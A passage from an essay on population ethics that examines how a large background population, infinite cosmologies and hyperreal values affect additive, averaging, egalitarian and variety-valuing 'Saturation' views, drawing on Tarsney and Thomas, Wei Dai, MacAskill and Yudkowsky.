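With four or more people in the background, adding the hundred is better. The critical-level view with a level of 5 agrees, since it counts the single person as 9 − 5 = 4 and the hundred as 100 × (6 − 5) = 100. To see why the views converge, suppose we add k people to a background of n. The new average is

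5 + Σ(wᵢ − 5)/(n + k),

where the sum runs over the added people. When n is huge, the denominators are almost the same for both groups, so the larger sum wins. In general, the critical level is the average welfare of the background. The same limit holds for variable value views, which multiply average welfare by a factor that grows with the population but levels off.

As the background population grows, egalitarian views converge on prioritarian ones, which add up welfare but give more weight to benefits for the worse-off. This requires that the distribution of welfare in the background stay fixed and that the measure of inequality vary smoothly. For example, one egalitarian view takes total welfare and subtracts the population size times a quarter of the average difference in welfare between two people. If half the background population is at 0 and half at 10, an extra unit of welfare for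 an added person counts as 1.5 if that person is below 0, 1 if between 0 and 10, and 0.5 if above 10.

One view that Tarsney and Thomas examined has no additive limit. It ranks people from worst-off to best-off, and each person's weight is a fixed fraction, say one half, of the previous person's. With at least ten people at 100 in the background, adding two people at 99 is better on this view than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. As the background grows, the weight of the best-off newcomer shrinks towards zero relative to that of the worst-off, which no additive view can match.

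The real background population is probably large. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ humans alive today. The whole universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach. Someone who rejects additivity out of concern for averages or equality may therefore make much the same choices as someone who accepts it.

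These theorems cover only views that rank worlds by how many individuals have each level of welfare, regardless of what their lives are otherwise like.

### Adding to what already exists

A thought experiment in Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* helps show how a bounded view of variety differs. You learn that you live in one of 100 identical simulations whose operators are running out of money. They can keep one simulation for certain, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of survivors is one either way, so someone who adds up the value of the copies is indifferent. Dai would keep one for certain, because extra identical copies seem to him to add little value.

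A commenter asked whether indifference would seem more reasonable if someone else were certain to keep another 50 copies running. Suppose n copies are worth n/(n + 1):

| Copies safe elsewhere | Gain from keeping one | Expected gain from the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| 50 | 0.00038 | 0.00013 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.99 × 10⁻⁸ |

With 10,000 copies elsewhere, the gamble is almost as good as the safe option. The value function is nearly straight over such a small part of its range, so the bounded view resembles an additive one within a single kind.

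The resemblance does not hold when we compare a common kind with a missing one. Suppose the background contains 10,000 red experiences, 5,000 purple ones and no green ones, all with a welfare of 1, and each colour contributes only to its own cell. One more purple experience adds about 4 times as much value as one more red one, and the first green experience adds about 50 million times as much. If the numbers of red and purple experiences keep growing in the same proportion, the ratio for purple stays at about 4, but the ratio for green grows without limit. If the saturation function levelled off faster, as 1 − e^(−x) does, even the ratio for purple would grow without limit.

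A large background therefore makes an agent with these values more interested in variety. It has little to gain from adding to common kinds, so it looks for kinds that don't exist yet.

### A universe that already contains everything

The universe may already contain every possible kind of thing. According to the theory of inflation, the early universe expanded extremely fast, and in most versions this expansion always continues somewhere. Garriga and Vilenkin argue that our part of the universe is therefore infinite and contains infinitely many regions as large as the one we can see. Each region has only finitely many possible histories, so they conclude that every history the conservation laws allow happens infinitely many times. They describe the argument as plausible but far from a rigorous proof.

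The reader who suggested copying Earth raised the possibility of an infinite universe as a problem for the Saturation View. If every possible kind of experience already exists in infinite numbers, every region of the landscape is saturated, and nothing we do can make the world better. The total view also has trouble with infinity, because adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves it unchanged. But the reader thought the problem was worse for the Saturation View, because a separable view at least lets us judge a local change good without considering the rest of the universe.

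Forethought's draft shows that the Saturation View does better than the total view in some infinite worlds. On the Saturation View, if a universe contains infinitely many copies of one kind of happy life, adding a few very different happy lives makes it better, because the universe lacked lives of those kinds. This advantage disappears if the universe already contains every kind of happy life. MacAskill admits that our universe may be like that, and that even if it isn't, we would struggle to find a kind that no other civilization has already produced.

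He considers two responses. One is to accept that a fully lit world is perfect and that further good lives add nothing to its value. The other, which he leans towards, is to measure intensity with hyperreal numbers. These extend the ordinary numbers with infinitely large ones and with infinitesimals, which are closer to 0 than any ordinary fraction. If a region has infinite intensity H, its brightness is H/(H + 1), which is slightly less than 1. Another experience with a welfare of 1 raises the brightness by

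(H + 1)/(H + 2) − H/(H + 1) = 1/((H + 1)(H + 2)).

This gain is infinitesimal but greater than 0, so the world is still better with the extra experience.

Comparisons between hyperreals can depend on an arbitrary choice made in constructing them. In Toby Ord's hyperreal version of the total view, a world whose successive generations have welfares of 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on has either infinite positive or infinite negative value, depending on that choice. MacAskill limits the problem by scoring every world with an ordinary number and using hyperreals only to break ties. He treats a tie as broken only if every way of constructing the hyperreals gives the same answer.

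Breaking ties this way violates the continuity axiom, which requires some gamble between lighting a dark region and doing nothing to be exactly as good as adding a copy to a saturated region. No such gamble exists, because the copy adds only infinitesimal value. Any ordinary chance of lighting the dark region, however small, is better than that, and no chance at all is worse. MacAskill can keep the axiom if he accepts that copies in a saturated region add no value.

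On either response, an agent that saw a one-in-a-trillion chance that some region was still dark would base its choices on that possibility. It would use infinitesimal gains at most to break ties.

Someone who values variety might instead ignore what happens very far away. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, discuss an art collector who values a painting because nothing else in the world is like it. If the universe is infinite, there are infinitely many identical paintings. They ask whether it might be enough for the painting to be unique within 10¹⁰⁰ parsecs, which is far beyond what we can observe.

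Restricting value to one's own surroundings can set agents with the same values against each other. Tarsney and Thomas describe two agents who care about average welfare but count only people who live in their own future. The first agent must create either a person at welfare 0 who will die before the second agent chooses, or a person at −1 who will live afterwards. The second agent then adds either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

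| First agent creates | Second agent adds | Average for the first agent | Average for the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at 0 | One at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Person at −1 | Three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The first agent therefore creates the person at −1. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5, which gives averages of 3.75 and 5. Agents who valued only the variety in their own surroundings could face similar conflicts, because one might count a life that another ignored.

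Dai also pointed out that if copies elsewhere make a life less valuable, perhaps we should hardly mind dying as long as our copies survive. He noted that most people's intuitions don't go that far, and that he had no theory to explain why. Knobe and colleagues suggest that some of our concerns don't depend on how common something is. A father comforting his crying daughter, for example, cares no less about her if infinitely many identical girls are crying elsewhere. This suggestion explains why her life matters to him, but not how much it adds to the value of the universe.

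### Which repetitions are boring

Whether a universe is full of copies also depends on what counts as the same kind. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* notes that people are happy with some repetition. They don't want to get bored with breathing or with obeying the same laws of physics every day. But playing one level of a video game until the end of time would be boring, and slightly changing the colours of the pixels wouldn't help.

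Yudkowsky suggested that novelty matters at a middle level. Breathing is so simple that we can't avoid repeating it, and it supports activities that aren't boring. Thinking is repetitive too, but so general that it leaves room for an immense range of thoughts. He imagined a conscious chess program that enjoys every game until it can watch its own code run and sees the same subroutines repeating. The games are still as varied, but the program now notices sameness at a level where it shouldn't look for novelty.

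For cases between these levels, Yudkowsky's rough test is whether an activity teaches something that earlier insights don't cover. By this test, people on a copied Earth need not be bored, because what they learn is new to them. A traveller who knew one of the Earths in every detail would learn nothing from visiting another. The test therefore gives different answers depending on whether we apply it to each inhabitant or to the universe as a whole.

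One commenter doubted that everyone shares this taste, since some people play Mario Kart thousands of times and still enjoy it. Yudkowsky allowed that aliens might have a different standard for what counts as repetition. A game level with 100 objects, each in any of ten shades, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions. Aliens who found every new shade exciting could fill 10⁵² lives with these versions and never repeat one, while we would see the same level played 10⁵² times. Aliens with a coarser sense of sameness than ours might look at one day in one human life and see no reason to look at the rest of our civilization.
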